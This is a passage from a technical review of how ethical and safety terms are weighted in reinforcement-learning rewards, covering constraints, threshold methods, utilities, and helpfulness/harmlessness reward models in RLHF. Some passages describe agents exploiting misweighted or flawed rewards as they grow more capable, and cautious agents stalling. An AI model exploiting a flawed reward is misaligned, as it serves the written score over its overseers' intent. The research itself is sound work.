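Sometimes a person on the bridge stood between the agent and the person in the water. The agent then waited a step for the bridge to clear, because a push lost it 1 point and a short delay reduced its reward very little. The ethical weight didn't affect this decision, since it multiplies the penalty for pushing and the reward for rescuing equally. The decision depended on the sizes of that penalty and reward, which someone had chosen beforehand. Strictly speaking, the existence proof doesn't cover such a state either, because the fastest rescue requires a push, so no policy does best on both parts of the ethical term.

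The reference policy is also very demanding. On another map, the person in the water was in no danger of drowning, and the agent could have delivered its parcel on the way by taking a slightly longer route. Instead, it took the shortest route to the person. Dargasz sees this as a drawback of always putting ethics first, since many people would find the detour acceptable. However, training episodes ended when the agent delivered the parcel, so it could not have rescued the person if it had delivered first. This may explain the choice of route. It may also explain why the agent walked around its destination when placed next to it, which Dargasz also links to always putting ethics first.

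Small changes to the map changed the required weight. Moving the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge raised it from 1.95 to 2.2, and moving a stationary person from one bridge to the other raised it from 1.95 to 2.49. After the dangerous spot moved, the old agent made 61 rescues in the 791 episodes that needed one. A new agent trained with the new weight made rescues in all 817 episodes that needed one. The new agent differed in both its training and its weight, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The old agent had learned to go to the wrong place, which probably explains much of its failure.

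Calculation time is a more serious limitation. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, the algorithm had not found a weight when it reached Dargasz's two-hour time limit.

### Calculating a weight for several agents

With several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the reference has to be a Nash equilibrium. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) studies a game in which two agents gather apples. Each needs ten to survive, and one is better at gathering than the other. They can put apples into a shared donation box and take them out. An agent gets 1 point for gathering an apple, loses 1 for giving one away, and loses 1 at every step when it has too few to survive. The ethical term gives 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking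 from the box without needing to.

The method splits the problem into single-agent problems. It holds one agent's policy fixed and finds the other's best ethical policy, then does the same with the roles swapped. These two policies form the reference equilibrium. The method then fixes each agent's reference policy in turn and calculates the smallest weight that keeps the other agent following its own reference policy. With room for five apples in the box, the weaker gatherer needs a weight of 2.6 and the stronger one 1.6. Both agents then train with the larger weight.

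The rewards give a rough check on these weights. A donation reduces task reward by 1 point and adds 0.7w, so it immediately increases total reward only if w is above 1.43. The calculated weights are somewhat higher, presumably because an agent cannot gather while donating.

Without the ethical term, both agents survived in 40% of 50 simulations. With it, both survived in all of them, whether the box held one, five or fifteen apples. The method works here because the reference policy is the best one for each agent whatever the other does. In many social situations, an agent's best action depends on what it expects from others, and a weight that makes good behaviour an equilibrium may then leave a bad equilibrium in place.

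This version needs a list of all states, and the two-agent game had 18,432 even after simplification. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025 conference paper) replaces the exact calculation with neural networks and a search. Its game has five agents, a survival threshold of 40 apples and more than 10⁶⁴ states. Efficient agents succeed in picking up an apple 85% of the time and inefficient ones 15%. One version of the game has two efficient agents and the other has four.

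They first train all agents with a learning algorithm that puts the ethical return strictly ahead of the task return, and use the result as the reference equilibrium. To find the weight, they start with a range from 0 to 10 and train the agents at the midpoint, 5. If the total ethical return comes within 4 points of the reference, the weight is high enough and the search continues in the lower half of the range; otherwise, it continues in the upper half. After six rounds, the range is narrower than 0.2. The search gave a weight of 2.5 for the game with two efficient agents and about 1.72 for the game with four.

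| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with no ethical term | 10% | 66% |
| Survival under the reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| Survival when trained with the chosen weight | 100% | 98% |

The agents in the last row learned independently, without the shared training used in the search. This supports the claim that the reward itself, rather than some feature of one algorithm, produces the behaviour.

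The search also found that at weights of 5 or more, the agents earned less task return and gained hardly any extra ethical return. In theory, task return should not fall this way, because raising the weight further above the threshold does not change which policy is best. The loss probably arises during learning. When w is large, the ethical term makes up most of the reward, and differences in task reward become hard to detect among the noise. If so, the useful weights lie in a limited range above the threshold, because near the threshold the agent can barely tell the right policy from the second-best policy, and far above it the agent learns its task badly.

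The test for a sufficient weight is fairly loose, since four points are about a tenth of the total ethical return in the game with two efficient agents and about a seventh in the game with four. Because the test adds up the returns of all agents, it can also miss a loss to one of them. In the game with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's task return was −7.9 under the reference policy and −18.1 after training with the chosen weight, while the average for the other four rose from 18.8 to 19.9. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather faster and left fewer apples for the inefficient one, which still survived in nearly every run.

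The search took one training run for the reference and six to find the weight, and those six averaged about 70 million steps each. That is practical for a grid game, but a company with a large model would find it harder to justify seven full training runs to set one weight. With several ethical terms, it would have to search over combinations of weights.

### Units, rare events and normalisation

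A designer who sets weights by hand has no reference policy and usually no threshold to aim for. The first problem is that the weight needed depends on the units of the reward. If the robot's owner starts recording pay in cents, the reward for the fast route rises from 10 to 1,000, and the weight needed to keep the robot at home rises from 2.5 to 250. A robot that still has w = 4 now scores the fast route at 984 and takes it.

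The litter game shows the same effect. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) reuses the game with ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10. The smallest sufficient weight rises from 0.7 to 7, and the agent's best behaviour is unchanged. Readers therefore cannot infer priorities from a published weight unless the scale of each term is published with it. Calculating the weight removes this particular problem, because the formula compensates for any change of scale.

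How often a penalty applies matters as much as its size. Suppose a robot loses 0.01 for every second it is late and 10 for a collision. A delay of 1,000 seconds then reduces the reward as much as a collision, which the designer may not have intended. Discounting also changes the balance. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per second, a collision 300 seconds from now counts as a loss of about 0.5 instead of 10.

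Rare events are also hard to learn from. If one trip in 1,000 ends in a collision, there is a 90% chance that a batch of 100 trips contains none, so most updates to the policy will reflect only the other reward terms. Raising the weight makes each penalty larger but not more frequent, and a huge penalty in one batch can disrupt what the agent has learned from other batches.

One remedy is to put all terms on a common scale. For example, the designer could divide each term by its range, so that the best and worst options differ by 1, but the effect of a weight would then depend on which options are available. Suppose the robot's pay is divided by 10 and its harm by 4. A weight of 1 on the new scale then corresponds to an old w of 2.5. If a new route appears that pays 20 and does a harm of 4, the designer has to divide pay by 20, and the same weight corresponds to an old w of 5. The new route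 has doubled the penalty per unit of harm, relative to pay, although nobody has changed their mind about harm.

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much a term varies, has a similar effect on rare events. If a collision counts as 1 and happens on one trip in 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.03, so each collision counts about 32 times as much after the division. When the robot improves to one collision in 10,000 trips, the factor rises to 100. Normalisation has therefore changed the weight, although some designers may like a penalty that grows as accidents become rarer.

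*Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art, a method for handling differences in reward scale, for agents that play many video games with very different scores. Earlier agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so in Ms. Pac-Man a pellet worth 10 points counted as much as a ghost worth hundreds. Pop-Art instead rescales the numbers that the network learns to predict, and adjusts the last layer at the same time so that predictions in the original units stay the same. When the reward is already a weighted sum, this makes learning steadier without changing the goal, but it doesn't help to choose the weights.

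Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, replace the weights with a limit on how far each objective may shift the policy in one update. Measuring pay in cents makes no difference to their method, MO-MPO, because the limit applies to the change in behaviour, not the reward. The drawback is that an owner who thinks one unit of harm cancels 2.5 units of pay cannot enter that ratio directly, and the designer still has to try several limits and look at the resulting behaviour. Training methods for language models have their own forms of normalisation, and some algorithms for constrained problems adjust a weight automatically during training.

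### Tuning by trial and error

Tuning a weight by looking at results can mislead a designer. The delivery robot's best policy switches from the most harmful option to the least harmful one as w rises from 2.4 to 2.6, then stays the same up to w = 200. A designer can try many values, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the weight hardly matters.

A mistake in the weight can also stay hidden until the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the owner's true w is 3, at which the robot should stay at home, but the designer has written 2.4. A robot that has discovered only the middle route would get −0.8 for going out and 0 for staying at home, so it correctly stays at home. Once it discovers the fast route, it goes out because the trip earns a reward of 0.4, although the trip is worth −2 at the owner's true weight. Getting better at maximising the written reward has made the robot's behaviour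 worse for the owner.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea on a larger scale in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and measured the results with the reward they took to be correct. One type of flaw was misweighting, in which the reward has the right terms but gives them the wrong importance. For example, a traffic controller's reward might put too little weight on acceleration, a proxy for carbon emissions, relative to travel time. They also varied the agents' capability, for instance through network size and training length. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the correct one, and in some cases the correct score dropped suddenly at a certain level of capability.

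The results are a reason not to tune weights on a small agent and then reuse them for a large one. They are weaker evidence about weights specifically, because the experiments also included rewards that measured the wrong quantity or covered too small an area or too short a time. The agents were also small compared with today's, so the exact thresholds are out of date, but the robot example shows that the mechanism does not depend on size.

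In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked experts in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a simple grid world in which an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's true aim was to spend as much time as possible not hungry. The experts could adjust the reward values, train an agent and try again. Many ended up with a reward that suited the learning algorithm they had used for testing but did worse with another one. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that has memorised its training data.

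They also found that experts tended to judge how good each situation was on its own and give it a matching number. Because the agent maximises the total reward, this can encourage the wrong behaviour even when the situations are ranked correctly. If being neither hungry nor thirsty is worth 1 and being hungry but not thirsty is worth 0.5, an agent that never leaves the water collects 0.5 at every step. Depending on how far away the food is, that may add up to more than the agent would get by taking a long walk to eat and becoming thirsty again on the way.

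One remedy is to score whole trips, as Knox and colleagues did with the crashed car and the parked car. They also suggest calculating the accident rate at which driving and not driving have the same expected reward. Suppose a car gets 10 for arriving, −100 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Although the penalty is ten times the reward, driving has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. The car would therefore drive even if it crashed on every twelfth trip, which no owner would accept. To make it stay parked unless the risk is below one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 10 million. The calculation takes a minute and needs no training run, so there is little reason to omit it.

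### Learning the weights from people

If people are bad at writing weights, a system could infer them from what people do or say. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as definitive. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Any other reward that leads to the same behaviour in those situations could therefore also be the true one.

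The designer of the delivery robot chose w = 4 with three options in mind, and the robot stayed at home. Any weight above 2.5 would have had the same result, so the robot should consider all of those weights possible. Suppose it can now take the trip from the previous section, which has a reward of 100 and a harm of 4. The trip scores 84 under the written weight, but it is worth taking only if the true weight is below 25, and the original design doesn't show whether it is. A robot that reasons this way can stay at home or ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test the approach with an agent that encounters lava for the first time after its designer wrote a reward for a world of grass and dirt. An agent that plans for the worst of the plausible rewards avoids the lava, but it will also avoid new things that are harmless.

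Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, use people's preferences to set the weights. Their system first learns separate reward functions from demonstrations by several experts, who may follow different norms. It then shows a person pairs of behaviours and asks which is better. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the weights that combine the learned rewards. This spares people from having to put a number on harm, which is much harder than comparing two behaviours.

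Comparisons can reveal a weight only if the person's preferences fit one. If an owner wants to limit harm to 2, their honest answers will imply conflicting values of w, for the reason given in the previous section. A system that allows for occasional mistakes will treat one of these answers as an error and still settle on a weight, and asking more questions won't help. Such contradictions are a sign that the form of the reward is wrong.

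### When the ethical term measures the wrong thing

All these methods take the ethical term as given or learn it from limited evidence. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that their calculation finds the weight needed for an agent to follow the ethical reward as written, but cannot show whether that reward is correct. They recommend that an ethics expert oversee the design.

Dargasz found gaps of this kind even in a small grid world. The thesis also includes an agent that reasons from explicit moral rules and uses a separate network for each duty. A simulated moral judge required this agent to stay off the bridge while somebody was on it. The reward penalised only pushes, so the agent walked onto the occupied bridge and stopped just short of contact. The judge also required it to rescue people in the order they had fallen in. The reward came only when nobody was left in the water, so the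 agent started with whoever was closest, sometimes someone it had just pushed in.

Changing the weight can make up for some measurement errors but not others. If the robot's sensors record exactly half of all harm on every route, doubling w corrects the problem. If they miss some kinds of harm and not others, no weight will correct it, and a higher one can increase the harm. Suppose the robot can also use an alley that pays 5 and does a harm of 6, none of which its sensors record. At w = 1, the fast route scores 6 and the alley 5, so the robot takes the fast route and does a harm of 4. At w = 4, the fast route scores −6 and the alley still scores 5, so the robot takes the alley and does a harm of 6.

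## Do constraints, priority orders or curved utilities work better than fixed weights?

A fixed weight on harm sets how much task reward makes up for one unit of harm. Many people who couldn't choose that number could still say how much harm is too much, or that avoiding harm matters more than task reward. Constrained methods start from a limit on harm, and priority orders start from a ranking of the objectives. Curved utilities still need numbers much like weights, but they make each additional unit of harm count for more than the one before.

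### A weight set by feedback

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its expected task return while keeping its expected cost, such as harm, within a limit d:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π (pi) is a policy, J(π) is its expected task return and C(π) is its expected total cost. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) lists robotics, navigation and power systems as areas where this kind of problem arises.

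The most common approach moves the limit into the objective with the help of a number λ (lambda), the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

For any given λ, the term λ·d is the same for every policy, so the agent is maximising its task return minus λ times its cost. This is a weighted sum with w = λ. The difference is that the designer doesn't choose λ. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost and updates the multiplier:

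λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

The step size η (eta) is a small positive number. λ rises when the cost exceeds the limit and otherwise falls, but never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose the delivery robot has an average harm limit of 2, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The robot takes the fast route, which causes a harm of 4, so each round adds 0.2 to λ. After 13 rounds λ is 2.6 and the robot stays at home. Harm is now 2 below the limit, so λ drops to 2.4 and the robot goes out again. From then on it alternates between the two options as λ moves between 2.4 and 2.6. At 2.5, both options score 0.

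Averaged over these alternating rounds, the robot earns 5 and does a harm of 2, the same as with the coin flip, which is the best possible result under the limit. No fixed weight singles out these odds, but the feedback produces them, because average harm equals the limit only if the robot takes the fast route half the time. But if the designer stops training after a round on the fast route, the robot will do twice the permitted harm. A policy that can choose at random can settle on the mixture itself. Like any other weight, though, λ never makes the middle route the best choice, so the constraint doesn't help an owner who wants the limit to apply to each trip.

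Feedback is most useful when circumstances change. Suppose the trip with a pay of 100 and a harm of 4 becomes available. A robot with a fixed weight of 4 always takes it. Under the constraint, λ rises to 25 and the robot takes the trip half the time, so average harm stays at 2. If the owner starts recording pay in cents, λ settles at 250 instead of 2.5 and the robot behaves as before. But a constraint rules out extra harm however much good the trip would do. If the new trip delivers urgent medicine, the owner might prefer the fixed weight.

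The limit must also be achievable. If every policy exceeds it, as in the factory where no schedule kept all the workers within both exposure limits, λ keeps rising until the task reward hardly matters. Singh and colleagues capped λ in their Craftax experiments. Once harm is below the limit, λ falls towards zero, so the agent has little reason to reduce harm further.

### Why the penalty overshoots

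The robot in the example changes its behaviour immediately, but a neural network needs many rounds. This delay makes harm swing above and below the limit because λ depends on the sum of all past excesses. The same happens when someone adjusts a shower by turning the tap a little further towards hot for every second that the water is too cold. By the time the water is warm enough, the tap is at its hottest setting so far, so the water then gets too hot. Similarly, λ peaks just as harm falls to the limit. The large penalty pushes harm well below the limit, λ slowly falls, and harm rises above the limit again.

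Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identify this update as integral control, an engineering method prone to such oscillations. They also point out that proofs of convergence assume λ changes more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect, which matters if it trains in the real world.

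They add two terms to the rule:

λ = max(0, K_P·(current excess) + K_I·(sum of past excesses) + K_D·(latest rise in cost))

This is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. The first term shrinks as soon as the cost starts to fall, so the penalty eases off earlier. The last term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. The middle term is still needed to hold the penalty at the required level when the cost sits steadily at the limit, because the other two terms are then zero.

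Stooke and colleagues tested this rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots travel to goals past randomly placed hazards. With the ordinary update, costs oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. The proportional term damped the oscillations while keeping task returns high across a wide range of K_I values. A large K_I also removed the cost oscillations, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots learned the task less well.

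The scale of the reward affects both λ and the settings of the controller, so Stooke and colleagues also rescaled the influence of cost on each update to match that of reward. Learning was then almost identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

Later results are less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after a lot of tuning. The paper's own method adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, to keep every episode within the budget. On a task in which a simulated car drives to goals, this method and PID control had similar task scores during training (2.81 and 2.91), but their average safety costs were 0.22 and 13.72. At least 99% of the new method's training episodes had a cost of zero, so the few bad ones must have had an average cost of at least 22.

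The advice on tuning is also inconsistent. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, warns that updating λ too fast causes oscillation, whereas Stooke and colleagues found that faster updates made the oscillations in cost smaller. Both could be right if the benchmark's warning refers to the penalty, which fluctuated wildly under fast updates in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. *Safety-Gymnasium* adds that setting K_P and K_D too high can cause oscillation. A designer who adopts a constraint to avoid tuning one weight may therefore have to tune three controller settings and a starting value for λ.

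A tight limit combined with an unsafe initial policy causes another problem, because the sum of past excesses grows very quickly early in training. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average, which can never exceed the largest excess so far. This prevents the early build-up but seems to enforce the limit less precisely. If the delivery robot's harm stayed exactly at the limit, the average excess would shrink to zero and the penalty would disappear. The harm would have to stay somewhat above the limit to sustain the λ of 2.5 that the robot needs.

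### Low-impact agents and thresholds

Under a strict priority order, the delivery robot never leaves home. Thresholded lexicographic methods are less extreme. They treat all options that meet a target on the first objective as tied, and choose between them by the second. If the target is a harm of at most 2, the middle route and staying at home tie on harm, so the robot takes the middle route because it pays more.

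Researchers have tried thresholds on low-impact agents, which try to avoid side effects. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list several measures of impact, which count departures from the default course of the world, irreversible changes, or the loss of the ability to reach certain states or pursue other goals. Moving a vase to another shelf departs from the default but is easy to reverse, while breaking it is hard to reverse. The best measure depends on the task.

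Vamplew and several co-authors tested a thresholded agent on four small grid worlds in a separate 2021 paper. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, describe these tasks and reuse them:

- Breakable bottles: the agent has to deliver two bottles along a short corridor. It can carry both at once, but then has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square between the ends.
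- Unbreakable bottles: the task is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- Sokoban: a box blocks the way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or push it aside, which takes more steps.
- Doors: the shortest path leads through doors that the agent should close behind it.

The agent receives a task reward and a separate safety penalty, for example −1 for each step with a bottle on the floor. The researchers evaluate it with a score that it does not receive. In the bottle tasks, this score is the task reward minus 50 for each bottle left on the floor at the end.

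With a well-chosen threshold, the agent learned the best behaviour, but it sometimes stalled during training. An agent carrying two bottles risks dropping one on the way to the destination. If that risk is unacceptable under the threshold, the agent stops making progress. It recovered only later, when it explored less and no longer got into this situation.

Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis. They expect it to become more likely as objectives are added, because every available action may be bad for at least one objective. They suggest an agent should ask a person for help when its cautious rule excludes the action it would have chosen using a plain sum and it has no other usable plan.

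### Penalising losses more than crediting gains

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, give two practical reasons to avoid thresholds. A designer may not know the right threshold in advance, and a priority that fades gradually may fit people's values better than one that suddenly ends. Their main alternative is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It applies a curve to the value of each objective and adds up the results:

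f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

SFELLA counts a gain of 4 as about 1.6, but a loss of 4 as about −53.6. A maximin rule would choose the option whose worst objective is least bad. SFELLA is a "soft" maximin because large losses dominate the sum, although gains still count.

For the delivery robot, the result depends on how the designer scales harm. The table shows SFELLA scores when they multiply harm by 1, 0.25 or 0.1 before applying the curve.

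| Option | Harm × 1 | Harm × 0.25 | Harm × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | −51.2 | 0.68 | 1.91 |
| Middle route | −4.8 | 0.96 | 1.39 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SFELLA can select the middle route, which no fixed weight can do. But it selects home at the first harm scale, the middle route at the second and the fast route at the third, so the designer still chooses a weight for harm by setting its scale inside the curve. The scale of pay matters much less. If the owner records pay in cents, the logarithm adds about 4.4 or 4.5 to the score of either trip, and the robot's choice at each harm scale stays the same.

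In their 2022 experiments, Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and then tested it for another 100, repeating the whole procedure 100 times. These are the hidden scores:

| Task | SFELLA, in training | Thresholded, in training | SFELLA, after training | Thresholded, after training | Weighted sum with safety × 100, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.5 | 1.8 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
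| Doors | 4.4 | 3.9 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −10.3 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 28.0 | 27.1 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 43.6 |

SFELLA did better than the thresholded agent during training on three tasks, which would matter for an agent that has to learn in the real world. It failed at Sokoban, where it often pushed the box into the corner. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety penalty by 10, SFELLA reached 40 there too, so the penalty's scale had caused the failure. Multiplying the penalty by 100 made SFELLA worse than the thresholded agent during training on the breakable bottles task.

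The last column weakens the case for both methods. The weighted sum scored only 27.4, 25 and −4 on the first three tasks with equal weights, but when the safety term was multiplied by 100, it matched the thresholded agent on all four tasks after training and did at least as well during training. Smith and colleagues included this setting to test robustness, so they hadn't tuned the weight for each task. In these small worlds, a large weight on safety was apparently enough to reproduce the priority order. The experiments therefore show differences in learning speed and sensitivity to scale, but don't show that a curve or threshold was necessary.

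Another experiment helps to explain why SFELLA learns faster. Smith and colleagues rounded the safety values before applying the curve, so that small improvements no longer changed the curve's output. On breakable bottles, the score in training fell from 6.6 with rounding to the nearest 0.01 to 4.1 with rounding to the nearest whole number and 1.4 with rounding to the nearest hundred. The agent seems to benefit when small improvements in safety count, and under a threshold they stop counting once the target is met.

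They also compared SFELLA with an earlier method, MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials). MORE uses −exp(−x) for gains as well as losses, so the score stays below zero however large the gain. They tested both in a small world where an agent must balance food and water and can also collect gold. When gold was worth 16 times its original value, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps collecting it, while the MORE agent spent 40. Beyond a certain value, the MORE agent visited the gold less often as it became more valuable.

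Smith and colleagues see this as evidence that SFELLA responds better to opportunities while remaining averse to losses. However, collecting the gold left the SFELLA agent with a steady deficit of about 2 in food and water per 1,000 steps. That trade would be acceptable if the objectives were interchangeable, like balances in two accounts at the same bank, but not if they represented needs such as food.

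### Four methods in one survival game

Singh and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between weights, constraints and utilities that apply to each episode. In Craftax, an agent gathers resources and tries to survive. They defined three ethical dilemmas in this game:

- No Killing: harmless animals are an easy source of food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
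- Sustainability: wood is valuable, but every unit beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- Proportional Force: killing a hostile creature more than five squares away is a violation, while closer kills count as self-defence.

They compared four training methods. The first subtracts 10 points for each violation, with variants that end the episode after the first violation, end it after the fourth or let it continue. The second is a weighted sum with five different weights on the penalty. The third is a Lagrangian method with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 violations per episode on average. The fourth maximises a utility that depends on the totals of each episode:

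u = g·(game return) − c·(number of violations)

The factor g is close to 1 while the episode stays within its allowance and close to 0 once it exceeds it. With an allowance of one violation and c = 1, an episode that earns 35 points is worth about 34 with one killing and about −2 with two. The smaller penalty c gives the agent some reason to avoid even the violation it is allowed. For a version with no allowance, the researchers set c to 10.

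They trained 183 agents, with three random seeds for each setting and a billion game steps for each run. All agents then played the same version of the game, with no penalties and no early endings. A detector counted every violation, because the game records only the first killing of each type of animal in an episode.

The four methods had similar trade-offs between average return and average violations. An agent without ethical training scored about 37 and killed a harmless animal in 95% of its No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero reduced the score to between 30.9 and 31.9 with every method. Singh and colleagues had expected the methods to perform similarly on averages because a weighted sum can reach the best trade-offs between them. If another method appeared to beat it there, that would suggest poorly tuned weights.

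The differences appeared in individual episodes. For No Killing, they compared three agents with similar returns over about 2,400 episodes each:

| Method | Average return | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, allowance of 1 | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
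| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent used its allowance in about half of its episodes but almost never exceeded it. Its advantage over the Lagrangian agent was consistent across seeds but small. In 2,400 episodes, it exceeded the allowance in roughly 10, compared with 31 for the Lagrangian agent. The two agents also had different limits, a maximum of one violation for the per-episode agent and an average of 0.5 for the Lagrangian agent.

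Part of the gap in the last column may come from the weighted agent's higher return, since agents with higher returns in this game generally commit more violations. Singh and colleagues regard that higher return as an advantage. The comparison with an agent given a stricter weight is stronger evidence for the method. That agent had a return of 32.9 and averaged 1.18 violations in its worst tenth, and the per-episode agent did better on both measures.

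The per-episode agent also observes its running totals, which could have explained its success. To check, Singh and colleagues gave the same information to agents trained on a weighted sum. One had a return of 32.5 and averaged 1.12 violations in its worst tenth, much like an ordinary weighted agent. This suggests that the utility made the difference, although the agents' returns were not exactly the same.

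Raising the allowance from one violation to two and then four did not increase the agent's return, which went from 34.2 to 34.0 and 33.2. The average number of violations in the worst tenth rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and 2.10. Most of the benefit of killing animals apparently came from the first kill.

On Sustainability, the gap was larger. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%. These figures need some caution, because if 10% of episodes have at least two violations, the worst tenth must average at least two. The figure of 1.14 therefore makes sense only as an average over seeds that behaved very differently, and one seed did collapse. Singh and colleagues also call this dilemma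 a weaker test, because the penalty for each violation was close to the value of the extra wood, so the agent had little reason to use its allowance.

The Proportional Force dilemma gave almost no evidence on the main question, because even the agent without ethical training rarely attacked from a distance. It did reveal a problem with a secondary method, in which a neural network learned the utility from pairs of episodes ranked by the researchers' own rule. No episode in the training data for this dilemma had more than one violation. At high returns, the learned utility ranked three violations above one, and agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming safer. In the other two dilemmas, a hand-written utility worked at least as well as a learned one.

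These results come from one game and three seeds. Discounting also made the per-episode rewards inexact, which lowered return by about 3 points on No Killing but helped on Sustainability. Singh and colleagues did not test *Saute RL*, which is also designed to keep each episode within a budget and would have been a closer comparison than the Lagrangian. Still, their advice seems reasonable. A constraint on the average is simpler and is enough when only the long-run average matters, as with power consumption. If each episode has to stay within a limit, the training should apply the limit to each episode.

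### Limits are value judgements too

Constraints and thresholds do not remove the value judgement that a weight requires. Somebody still has to decide that one dead animal per episode is acceptable and two are not, and no algorithm can justify that choice. A limit also implies an exchange rate between pay and harm. With an average harm limit of 2, the delivery robot gives up 2.5 units of pay for each unit of harm it avoids, a rate the owner may never have considered.

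They can make it easier to see, though. An owner can understand a limit of one killing per episode and check it against a log. To interpret the weight of 0.1 in the Craftax study, the owner would need to know that it multiplies a penalty of 10, which deducts one point per killing, and that a killing is worth about 2.5 points to the agent. Changes of scale during training also leave the limit unchanged. In *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the update for λ divides each excess by a scaling factor, which changes the size of the steps but not the physical limit.

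Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to state the value choices behind their benchmarks instead of assuming that everyone agrees with them. They are also sceptical of fixed rules, which can fail when a situation is ambiguous or changes. A readable limit is still a fixed rule, so it has the same weakness.

The argument for readable limits also depends on being able to count the harm. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a language model under a limit of 1.495 on a cost score that another model calculates. Few people could say what a score of 1.495 means. The limit was chosen because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and choosing it that way is much like tuning a weight.

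Even a limit in familiar units may measure the wrong thing. The Proportional Force rule treats any kill from more than five squares away as excessive, even when the agent is defending itself against an archer. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Readers can spot it in the rule without knowing anything about reinforcement learning, but it would be much harder to spot if they had only a weight.

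## How are several reward terms combined when language models are trained?

No sensor can measure how harmful a paragraph is, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score a language model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model is the agent, and the score is its reward.

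Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and a 2-point gap raises this to 88%. The gap reflects how reliably people prefer one answer, not how important the difference is. A developer with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness therefore can't assume that a point on each matters equally. A score of 0 has no special meaning, because adding a constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

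Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organised answer is more helpful in the narrow sense and a refusal is safer, but a model that refuses everything is useless.

### Adding, multiplying or setting a limit

Suppose a user asks about a chemical that has both ordinary and dangerous uses. The model could give a detailed answer or a general one, and graders score each from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and safety.

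| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Product | Most helpful answer with safety of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.40 | Excluded |
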